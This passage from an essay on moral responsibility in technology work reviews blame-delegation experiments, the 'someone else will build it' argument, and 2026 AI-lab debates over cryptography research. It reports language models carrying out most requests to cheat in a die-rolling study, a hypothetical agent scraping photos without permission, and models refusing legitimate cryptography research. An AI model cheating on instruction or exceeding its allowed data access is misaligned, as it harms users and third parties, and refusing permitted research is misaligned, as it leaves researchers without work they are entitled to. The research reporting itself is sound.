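In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people escape blame by handing over a decision, which interviews can't establish. Students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40, among groups of four. Player A could choose a fair division, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave A and B 9 points each and the other two 1 point each. A could also leave the choice to B, who had just as much to gain from the unfair division. One of the other two players could then pay a point to deduct up to seven points in total from the rest of the group.

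When A chose the unfair division, the players assigned A an average punishment of 4.27 points. When A delegated and B chose the same division, A's punishment fell to 1.31 points and B's was 3.96. People seemed to anticipate this, since 17% of those in A's position delegated when they couldn't be punished and 56% did when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning A 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being openly unfair. In a version with ten rounds, the punishers never learned to blame A more, and A delegated more often as the rounds went on.

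Delegating can reduce blame even when the delegate is a machine or has no real power. In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of producing an unfair result. A was then punished 2.98 points for an unfair result, compared with 4.64 for choosing it directly. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people could shift blame even to someone whose only options were two unfair divisions.

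These experiments measure blame from other people, but moral disengagement is about whether people blame themselves. The only hint about conscience is that 17% delegated even when nobody could punish them. They risked losing money for no obvious benefit, perhaps to avoid seeing themselves choose the unfair division.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports an experiment that varied whether one person's choice could make a difference. Of the 252 participants, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or take nothing and save it. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Each person who took the money received €10, but if even one did, all eight of the group's mice died. Every group lost its mice, and significantly more people took the money in groups than alone, although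 a decisive choice in a group would kill eight mice instead of one. The less likely people thought it was that their own choice would matter, the more likely they were to take the money.

Participants who thought that refusing would achieve nothing were probably reasoning correctly, because a refusal saves the mice only if all seven others refuse too. If each of the others has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven do is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If each has a 50% chance, it is below 1%. Dahl and Waltzer would be unlikely to call this reasoning disengagement. Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when participants chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer, so the pattern doesn't depend on how people feel about mice.

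But the result depends on a rule that one person is enough to cause the harm. All six members of Ines's team agreed to release the crowd tracker. If the company required all six signatures, one refusal would have stopped or at least delayed it. Ines could also have asked her colleagues what they thought before she signed, which the participants could not do. A team that wants its members to feel responsible could therefore let any one of them hold up a release. The risk is that each member signs without checking, assuming the others have.

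### When the delegate is an AI agent

AI agents now write code and run experiments, so researchers can delegate work that once needed a colleague. Suppose Ines tells an agent to improve tracking in dense crowds by Friday but doesn't say what data it may use. The agent then downloads thousands of holiday photographs from social media without permission.

Vague instructions to machines make dishonesty easier, according to the 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In two of them, participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned more for reporting higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. When they reported the numbers themselves, 95% were honest. The share was about 75% when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll, about 50% when they chose examples to train it on, and about 15%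 when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get the machine to lie without telling it to.

Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people, but the machines complied more often. Three of the four language models fully carried out 98% of the requests to cheat, and the fourth carried out 79%. Many of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The models, which included GPT-4, are old, so current ones may refuse more often. The results for the dial should stay relevant for longer because they are about people.

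People may also attract less blame for a failure when they have delegated the task to a machine. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) asked 149 people to solve logic puzzles on which another participant's pay depended. They could let their own answers count or delegate to a person or a machine, depending on their group. The machine was programmed to be as accurate as the people in the room. The participants then rewarded or punished one another for each possible outcome. For a wrong answer, people who had relied on their own work received an average reward of 8.53 units of experimental money, and people who had delegated to the machine received 12.96. Delegating to another person made no significant difference (7.29 and 8.26).

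Feier and colleagues conclude that people can rid themselves of guilt more easily through machines, but they measured rewards from others, not anyone's feelings. The result for machines was only just statistically significant (p = .041). Participants also didn't exploit the leniency much, if at all, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be chance.

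Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the opposite. In four studies, people imagined a mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. In one study, observers rated a human employee's responsibility for a serious mistake at 65.6 on a 100-point scale if the other member was an AI, and 51.4 if it was another person. People also held themselves 7 to 10 points more responsible when they imagined working with an AI. The best-supported explanation was that they saw the AI as less autonomous, and so less able to have acted otherwise.

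These findings are compatible because they concern different situations. Köbis and colleagues recorded what people asked for before anything had gone wrong. The delegators in Feier's experiment gave an entire honest task to a machine that was as good as a person, so its failure looked like bad luck. The employees in Nyilasy's stories made a decision jointly with an AI, and observers who thought the AI had little freedom to choose could blame only the human.

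Ines's vague instruction might therefore make it easier for her to start something she would not have done herself, and still leave her with most of the blame. If her colleagues find out about the photographs, they may well hold her more responsible than if a human assistant had downloaded them. They might be more lenient if she had given a well-tested agent a narrow task and it had failed in a way she couldn't foresee. This is an extrapolation, since none of the experiments involved researchers supervising agents, and people who only imagine being at fault face no real consequences.

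### When someone really has little control

Many people who say they were not responsible for a harm are right. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) starts from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that people are responsible for something only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. The university group that filmed in daylight could not control what a police officer did years later. If it said clearly that all the videos were from daytime, it did most of what anyone could expect.

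"I'm not responsible" can also be true in one sense and false in another. Porter and colleagues distinguish being a cause of an outcome, having a duty because of one's role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Ines is one cause of the wrongful stop. Her role may cover only the light correction, and a court would probably not hold her liable. Whether she is morally responsible depends on what she knew and could have done about it, which can't be determined from her job description alone.

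Developers usually have only partial control over how their work is used. One team in Widder and Nafus's study removed tools from its software that would have made it easy to turn a system that detects faces into one that identifies people. A determined user could still train such a system, but it would take more work. An engineer who asks only whether he or she can prevent a misuse will nearly always answer no, and may overlook ways to make it harder. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible. Authorities can already penalise intermediaries. American regulators, for example, fined the phone company Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice.

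People also have some control over how much they know. The technical lead at the virtual-reality firm was trying to stay out of conversations with customers. Another engineer in the same study wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used, and for what purpose. If both turn out to have contributed to the same harm, they may have known equally little about it, but only the second engineer tried to find out.

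### Naming an owner for each risk

A company can reduce the confusion by naming one person responsible for each serious risk. Porter and colleagues say that such a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Saying that everyone is responsible for ethics is not clear enough. The company could instead state that Tomas decides whether to sell to customers who may track demonstrators, and that he must give his reasons in writing. Ines would then know whom to tell about the news report, and Tomas could not say that he was one of six.

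Naming an owner is a good remedy for diffusion of responsibility, but it could make displacement worse. The rest of the team may stop thinking about demonstrators because that is Tomas's job, and the delegation experiments suggest that outsiders would mostly blame him too. A cynical company could give the title to a junior employee with no power to refuse a sale. Tomas therefore needs access to the contracts, the authority to delay a release, and a bonus that doesn't depend on meeting the release deadline. His colleagues should still have a duty to tell him what they know.

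For risks that cross from one organisation to another, Widder and Nafus suggest that everyone who handles a model could add what they know to its model card, a document that describes how well it works and where it fails. Customers could also ask suppliers harder questions and put the answers into contracts. In the invented chain, the university would write "daylight only", Ines's team would report accuracy at night separately, and the police would learn when to check a match, without any of them having to control the whole chain. Widder and Nafus haven't tested this, and their interviews give reason for caution, because some teams already left their model cards to contractors. They also discuss a more radical option, which is to build software with the people it affects instead of assembling general-purpose parts. One such project took 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers,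 then six months of fortnightly ones, to produce a patient intake form.

When AI agents do the work, the owner could approve the instructions as well as the results. Ines would then have to write "use only videos we have permission to use" before the agent started, and could not later say the question had never come up. Köbis and colleagues found that an explicit ban in the user's instructions reduced cheating by the models more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity did, although the ban did not always eliminate cheating.

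## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Ines could accept responsibility for what her crowd tracker does and still keep improving it, because a rival firm will sell the police something similar if her company doesn't. The replacement argument claims that abstaining is pointless because someone else would do the same work. Much of this argument is a prediction about other people, which is sometimes correct.

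### The premises and two philosophers

In its plain form, the argument runs like this:

1. If Ines doesn't build the tracker, someone else will.
2. The result will then be at least as bad as if she had built it.
3. Building something is wrong only if it leads to a worse result than refusing.
4. So it isn't wrong for Ines to build it.

People who say "better us than a less careful rival" also predict that the rival's version would do more harm, perhaps because the rival would sell to any police force that asked. If they are right, Ines may even have a duty to build the tracker.

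The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will continue without him, and that the post will otherwise go to a man without scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should obviously accept, but Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He thought that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that it is an attack on George's integrity to require him to drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce better results.

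Williams can therefore accept every prediction and still reject the conclusion. The usual reply is that George's integrity does not help the people his zealous replacement helps to kill. That reply is strong if George really would slow the research. But he has only his colleague's word that he would, and because he needs the money, he has a strong motive to believe it.

Jonathan Glover gave more weight to results in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), but he thought that people claim to make no difference far too readily. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing one bean, yet they all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole. He also considered side effects,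 such as how one person's choice influences what others are willing to do. Ines's case is different because her rival would replace the whole product, but she too needs to work out what difference she makes before claiming to make none.

### The arithmetic

Suppose another firm would build the same system with probability *q*, after a delay of *d* months. Let *H* be the total harm the system does and *h* the extra harm for each month that it arrives earlier. If nobody else would have built it, Ines's company adds all of *H*. If somebody else would have, the company only brings the system forward, which adds *h* × *d*. On average, the company therefore adds:

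(1 − *q*)*H* + *q* · *h* · *d*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the total harm is 100 units, the chance of replacement is 90%, and the replacement would arrive six months later, with each month causing 2 units of harm. The company then adds 10 units for the chance that nobody replaces it and 10.8 for the earlier arrival. Together these make 20.8 units, about a fifth of the total harm, even though replacement was 90% likely. The added harm is zero only if replacement is certain and either there is no delay or the earlier arrival does no harm.

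The calculation changes if the company is more careful than its rival. Suppose its tracker would cause 70 units of harm instead of 100, and customers who buy it don't buy the rival's. The table shows this case and some variations, all with invented numbers.

| Case | Calculation | Harm added |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' systems are equally harmful | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 12 | 20.8 |
| The same, but replacement is certain | 12 | 12 |
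| The company's system is safer and keeps the rival's off the market | 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × (12 − 30) | −9.2 |
| The safer system has only a 50% chance of keeping the rival's off the market | 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × (12 − 15) | 4.3 |
| The safer system keeps the rival's off the market but starts a race that adds 15 | −9.2 + 15 | 5.8 |

A company that argues "better us than them" can be right that building prevents harm, but only if it is safer than its rival and takes the rival's place. Its success must also not lead other firms to spend more and test less.

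The probability that someone else will build the system instead also depends partly on what the company does. If two firms each build a tracker because they expect the other to, both predictions come true, even though neither tracker was inevitable.

The replacement argument is usually stronger for a junior employee than for a leading company. If Ines resigns, her employer may fill her post within weeks, so her departure may change little unless her skills are rare. But if a company with a year's lead over everyone else stops, the delay in the formula is that year.

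### Experiments on the replacement excuse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested moral restraint in markets using a choice between €10 and a mouse's life, which Falk and colleagues also gave to groups. Of the people who decided alone, 46% took the money and let the mouse die. Others traded in a market, where a seller had a mouse and a buyer had €20. If they agreed on a price, they split the money and the mouse died. The share of sellers willing to trade for €10 or less was 72% with one buyer and one seller, and 76% with seven buyers and nine sellers.

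In Falk and Szech's larger market, a seller who refused might only leave the buyer to another seller. In the market with one seller, nobody could step in, yet nearly as many sellers agreed to trade. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway therefore can't explain most of the increase. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir, in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), reproduced the main result but found that repeated play, rather than trading, caused it. Falk and Szech's traders had several rounds to get used to the idea, whereas people who decided alone chose once.

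Bartling and Özdemir studied this excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023) by comparing situations in which another participant could take a selfish option if the first declined with situations in which nobody else could. People did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to be selfish if somebody else could step in.

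This is a task choice in a laboratory, but it suggests that a norm against the work could help, even if nobody settles how likely someone else is to do it. Under such a norm, somebody else can still do the work, but people stop treating that as a reason to do it themselves. Machine learning has few norms of this kind about which systems to build, so researchers may find the excuse unusually persuasive.

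### How AI laboratories make the argument

When AI laboratories make this argument, they mostly point to less careful rivals. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. On 24 February 2026, the company released a new version that dropped this approach (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise*, 2026).

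Anthropic conceded that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". Its argument was therefore a reason to prepare for a future decision, and could not by itself justify training any particular model. To justify training one with this argument, the company would have to estimate how soon rivals would catch up if it paused, and how much its own releases speed up its rivals' work.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, credits Anthropic with being honest about its constraints, which GovAI thinks is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. But GovAI also fears that other companies will "use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments". If they do, a careful company's reasoning about the race will have made the race worse. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treats the change as a matter of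 trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic already had competitors when it published its first policy in 2023, so competition was a foreseeable reason for breaking the promise.

Laboratories have since said they would rather go slower. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 30 November, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

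A company that sincerely believes competition forces it to build AI should want rules that bind its rivals too, so these requests are consistent with sincerity. Self-interest could also explain them. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want regulation "to cement their market position and block new competitors". The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) explains that they had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

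OpenAI's slowdown in August is better evidence than any of the requests, because it came before the laboratories' joint change of tone. It suggests that a leading company can slow down without waiting for the rest, but it doesn't show how long the company could continue to do so.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In late 2026, the laboratories had to apply the argument to research on using AI to break encryption. Encryption protects online payments and private messages with mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in any reasonable time, and AI models were getting better at such problems. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could if they spent enough computing power on it.

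Sources told Reuters that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States, then asked all three to pause this research, and that they did. The report, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

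*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making them. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

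Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cited her the next day in a joint statement. They revealed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". They did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

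Goldwasser's point about adversaries is a replacement argument, so the delay matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes the investor Nic Carter, who expects freely available Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz guesses about 12 months. In the formula, a longer lag makes going first more harmful, though Carter presents the lag as a reason to continue. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the added harm rises from 20.8 at six months to 26.2 at nine and 31.6 at twelve.

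A pause that only postpones the discovery of an attack could still prevent much of the damage, because organisations are already replacing the vulnerable algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, so an attack that a foreign laboratory discovers that autumn should have fewer targets than the same attack would have today.

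However, the formula counts going first as a harm, even though finding a weakness isn't the same as exploiting it. The laboratories reported their discoveries to the government, which then urged everyone to upgrade sooner. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that AI could hardly have become good at code-breaking at a better time, because the world was choosing new algorithms and needed to know which ones would withstand attack. If Green is right, early discovery may prevent harm, which would make *h* negative. Daniel Castro (2026) likewise warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed. The case for early discovery is stronger than Goldwasser's point about adversaries, because it would hold even if the laboratories had no rivals.

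Mowshowitz accepts that a pause leaves defenders ignorant of what will break, and that discoveries would come quickly once the laboratories resumed, but he would still pause "if the consequences are bad enough". Continuing also carries a risk of theft. VandeHei mentions that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. If that happened, a careful laboratory would be supplying the less careful rival it hoped to beat, so whether "better us than them" is true depends on the laboratory's own security.

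Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI argued that it might as well publish its methods because somebody else would. Publishing an attack gives it to everyone at once, while a rival would need months to find it. Cryptographers also have a strong norm against releasing a dangerous attack before people can protect themselves, and Bartling and Özdemir's results suggest that the excuse "someone else will do it anyway" has little appeal where such a norm exists.

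The safeguards can also hinder legitimate research. On 8 December, Paul Grubbs reported in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that Anthropic had forbidden customers to use Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expected this to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model. Because few people are cryptographers, even that small share could include much of their work. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, wrote that models were already refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research. He called broad restrictions "an unmitigated disaster" and expected large companies to negotiate exceptions that small firms and independent researchers would not get.

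Goldwasser is probably right that a pause can't keep the mathematics secret for long, but a year's delay may be all that banks and phone companies need. Defenders need to know what is weak, which is the best reason to continue, but they don't need every laboratory employee and customer to look for it. According to Grubbs, the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked for something close to this, with small teams continuing the work in cooperation with the agency. This would still give defenders some warning and would reduce the risk of theft. It would also let a spy agency learn early of weaknesses that it might prefer to exploit, which is a good reason to include independent cryptographers.

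### When the argument holds, and what an agreement would do to it

The replacement argument is sound as a claim about results when somebody else would almost certainly do the work soon, their version would be at least as harmful, and one's own involvement doesn't hurry or embolden anyone. This may be true for an engineer whose employer could replace her within a fortnight, or for a researcher with a small improvement that several other groups are about to publish. Even then, the argument shows only that refusing won't help the demonstrators. Ines may still refuse because she doesn't want to be the one who helps the police follow them, and Williams would not think her foolish for that.

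The argument that someone else will build it anyway is an excuse when the speaker has never tried to estimate the chance of replacement or the delay, can't name a plausible rival, or sticks to the conclusion even after that rival drops out. If a company tells investors it is a year ahead and tells critics competitors would release the same thing tomorrow, at least one claim is wrong. As with "the clinician decides", it also helps to ask whether the speaker would accept the argument from a competitor.

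A binding agreement would defeat the argument by making its prediction false. Suppose Ines's company and its rivals agree not to sell trackers to police forces that follow demonstrators, and accept inspections and large fines for violations. In the invented example, if the chance that someone else will build the system falls from 90% to 20%, a company that builds it anyway adds 80 + 2.4 = 82.4 units of harm, four times as much as before. An unenforced promise would change much less, because each firm would suspect the others of cheating.

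AI companies may not be legally free to agree among themselves to slow down. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A law would avoid this problem and bind companies that don't want to join. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of VandeHei and Allen's column, quotes Amodei: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." His proposals include independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. But the companies would still have to settle what should trigger a slowdown. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agree on measuring but not on the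 limit that should trigger one.

An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory, so it could not guarantee that nobody else would do the work, but it could lengthen the delay before someone did. If Reuters' sources are right, three fierce competitors stopped the same research within a few months of one another because a government asked them all to. None of them could then justify continuing by pointing to the other two. They could still point to China, but by Carter's and Mowshowitz's estimates China was six to twelve months behind, and defenders could use those months to replace the weakest cryptography.

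## Overlooked consequences and ways to make them visible

Any estimate of the difference a project makes has to start from the harm the finished system does. Ines can't make one for her crowd tracker because she doesn't know how many demonstrators the police have followed home. Suppose her company keeps complaints about its products in a folder that every engineer can open, and Ines knows where it is but has never looked inside. If she avoids the folder so that she won't have to think about what she finds, she is engaging in distortion of consequences rather than simply lacking information.

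Spiekermann (2013) argues in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that people ought to find out a fact when doing so is easy and knowing it would help them act better. Opening the folder meets both conditions. Tracing everyone who attended the demonstration would not be easy, so Ines could reasonably leave that to a journalist.

### The choice not to find out

Researchers call it wilful ignorance when people avoid information about how their actions affect others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes the standard experiment. One participant chose between two payments for themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the partner $1, and option B gave each of them $5. When choosers knew both people's payments, 74% gave up a dollar and picked B.

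Other choosers knew only their own payments. There was an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped between the two options, in which case A was better for both people. Choosers could find out by clicking a free button. Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. When A did leave the partner with $1, only 37% of all choosers in this group picked the fair option, half the share among people who had known the partner's payments from the start.

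Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title as the paper it discusses, used paper folders to rule out the possibility that some people just didn't bother to click. Choosers had to open either a folder that revealed the partner's payments or one that didn't. Both took the same effort, and the experimenters could not see who chose what. About half still opened the uninformative folder, and fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 students made these decisions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

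The average effect across many studies is smaller. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two members of the team, reports that 55% acted altruistically when they knew the consequences and 39% when they could avoid knowing. So out of every 100 people, roughly 45 keep the larger payment even when they know whom it hurts, 39 are generous even when they could avoid knowing, and 16 are generous only when they are given the information. More information would mainly change what those 16 do.

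The meta-analysis also found that people who chose to learn how their actions would affect others were seven percentage points more likely to act altruistically than people whom the experimenters had simply told. If laziness or confusion were the only reasons for not looking, those who looked would be an ordinary mix of generous and selfish people. Generous people seem to seek the information out, which suggests that some of the others avoid it to spare themselves a hard choice.

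That doesn't mean people always stay ignorant to give themselves an excuse. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) reviewed the same literature and found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. Some experiments, including one with Norwegian participants, found no effect on generosity, and inattention may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance. Spiekermann adds that some people may sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when the harm is certain. Dahl and Waltzer would call that a lenient moral standard rather than an escape from a strict one. That standard would not help Ines much, since she has read a news report about what the police do and isn't facing a coin toss.

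The most useful finding for employers comes from an experiment that Grossman and Hua describe. Far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when it appeared by default and they could decline it. Ines's company could apply this by sending every team a monthly summary of complaints, next to the accuracy figures it already sends. Ines could still avoid learning about the complaints, but she would have to do something, such as delete the message.

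Appeals to sympathy are less promising. Grossman and Hua report that attempts to evoke empathy did not change how many people avoided the information. In Scientific American, Vu and her co-author suggest putting less moral emphasis on such decisions, because people avoid the truth when they expect it to make them feel bad about themselves. A plain table of complaints may therefore reach more engineers than a message urging them to think of the victims.

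### Harms that nobody was avoiding

People overlook many consequences without deceiving themselves. Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Security and Privacy Software Creators' Perspectives on Unintended Consequences*, interviewed 14 people who make products such as secure messengers and privacy-protecting browsers. The interviewees wanted to protect their users, and the researchers expected them to have strong values. Yet they often overlooked harms outside their speciality, such as shutting out people with disabilities, and dealt with other harms only when users complained. Most of their organisations had not assigned anyone to look for such problems.

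Academic researchers have similar reasons for missing harms. Ramulu and colleagues cite a study by Do, Pang and others in which computer scientists blamed a lack of formal procedures, the pace of publishing, and their reliance on university review boards to point out problems. Those boards mostly protect study participants. A board might check that Ines's volunteers agreed to be filmed but never ask about the people the police would later follow.

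How well a remedy works depends on whether a researcher overlooked a consequence or is avoiding it. One good question may be enough for a researcher who never thought of demonstrators, but a researcher who prefers not to think about them can answer it in a sentence and forget it.

### Showing developers what their choices do

*Deciding on Personalized Ads* (Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea, 2021) tested whether it helps to describe a consequence at the moment of decision. In the experiment, 400 people with experience of building mobile apps imagined that they part-owned a small software company. They set up advertising for a finance app and a game, using an invented advertising network. Their main choice was between personalised ads, which rely on data about each user, and non-personalised ones. Each participant saw this choice in one of six wordings.

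| What the wording emphasised | Chose non-personalised ads | Odds ratio compared with neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 31% | – |
| Higher or lower revenue | 25% | 0.50 |
| A label that users would see in the app store | 39% | 1.38 |
| Higher revenue or higher privacy | 45% | 2.48 |
| Unrestricted or restricted data processing | 51% | 3.45 |
| Lower or higher user privacy | 69% | 11.06 |

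Only the last two differed significantly from the neutral wording. The paper describes people who saw the privacy wording as 11.06 times more likely to choose non-personalised ads, but this figure is an odds ratio. The share of such choices slightly more than doubled, from 31% to 69%, and the odds rose roughly fivefold, from 0.45 to about 2.2. The statistical model's ratio is larger because it allows for differences between participants, such as how much they usually prioritise privacy.

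The privacy wording explained that personalised ads use people's past behaviour, such as the sites they visited and the places they had been, and labelled them as worse for privacy. The wording about data processing gave much the same facts without the word "privacy", and 51% chose non-personalised ads. The facts alone therefore seem to have had a considerable effect, and the label probably added to it.

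When participants had to choose between privacy and revenue, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058). The plausible range for the odds ratio, from 0.97 (practically no effect) to 6.35, is too wide to conclude that money cancels out concern for privacy. The wording of this choice also left out the sentence about sites and places, so participants had less reason to picture what users would lose.

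Several of the participants' explanations resemble the excuses Bandura described. Seven people who chose personalised ads thought that users don't care about privacy. Another trusted that a smart customer "should know how ads work", which leaves the responsibility with the customer. But the most common reasons were that personalised ads earn more and that users find them more relevant, and these may well be true. The participants were also no more protective of finance app users than of game players, so without prompting they apparently didn't give much weight to how sensitive the data was.

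### Fictional users and a map of who is affected

Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability*, tried to make the people a design affects easier to imagine. They asked 79 computer science students in Canada to consider a fictional product similar to Ines's, a facial recognition system for a shopping centre. The students rated the priority of 27 possible features from 1 (don't implement) to 4 (high). Each feature was written as a wish, such as a shop owner's wish to see where shoppers went after leaving the shop, or a manager's wish to spot people in distress.

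Before the experiment, the researchers revised the list until six people from different cultural backgrounds agreed that nine features were good for society, nine bad and nine neutral. One group of students also received personas, which are descriptions of fictional users with names, pictures and goals. A second received a stakeholder map, a diagram of the groups the system affects. A third received both, and a fourth received neither.

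Students who received only personas gave the antisocial features an average priority of 1.98, compared with 2.46 among students who received no extra material. The personas-only group had 58% lower odds of giving such a feature a higher priority. Personas did not raise the priority of the beneficial features, and the map had no significant effect on either kind of feature.

These results are modest evidence for personas and little evidence against maps. Only 16 students received personas alone. The 24 who received personas and a map averaged 2.15, which was not significantly different from the control group. A map has no obvious reason to undo the effect of a persona, so chance may explain some of the gap between these two groups. The team had calculated that it needed 104 students but had only 79, so it could easily have missed a small effect of the map.

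The result is hard to apply to the crowd tracker for two reasons. First, Ayoola and colleagues deliberately removed features that people disagreed about, and better tracking in dense crowds is such a feature because it helps both to find lost children and to follow demonstrators. Second, personas usually describe users. The demonstrators don't use the tracker, so they would get a persona only if somebody on Ines's team had already thought of them. Stakeholder maps are designed to include people who are affected by a product but don't use it, which is a reason to test the maps again with more participants.

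Both experiments measured task choice. Tahaei's participants gave up imaginary revenue, and Ayoola's students had no product to release or customers to disappoint. A developer whose bonus depends on advertising might read the same privacy warning every day and soon stop noticing it.

### What conferences ask authors to write

Employers can't show researchers the consequences of a new method on a dashboard, but nearly all researchers want to publish, so conferences have tried to make them describe the consequences in their papers. In 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of broader impact. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) quotes the instruction: "Authors should take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes." The statement did not count towards the page limit, and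 NeurIPS gave little guidance on how to write it.

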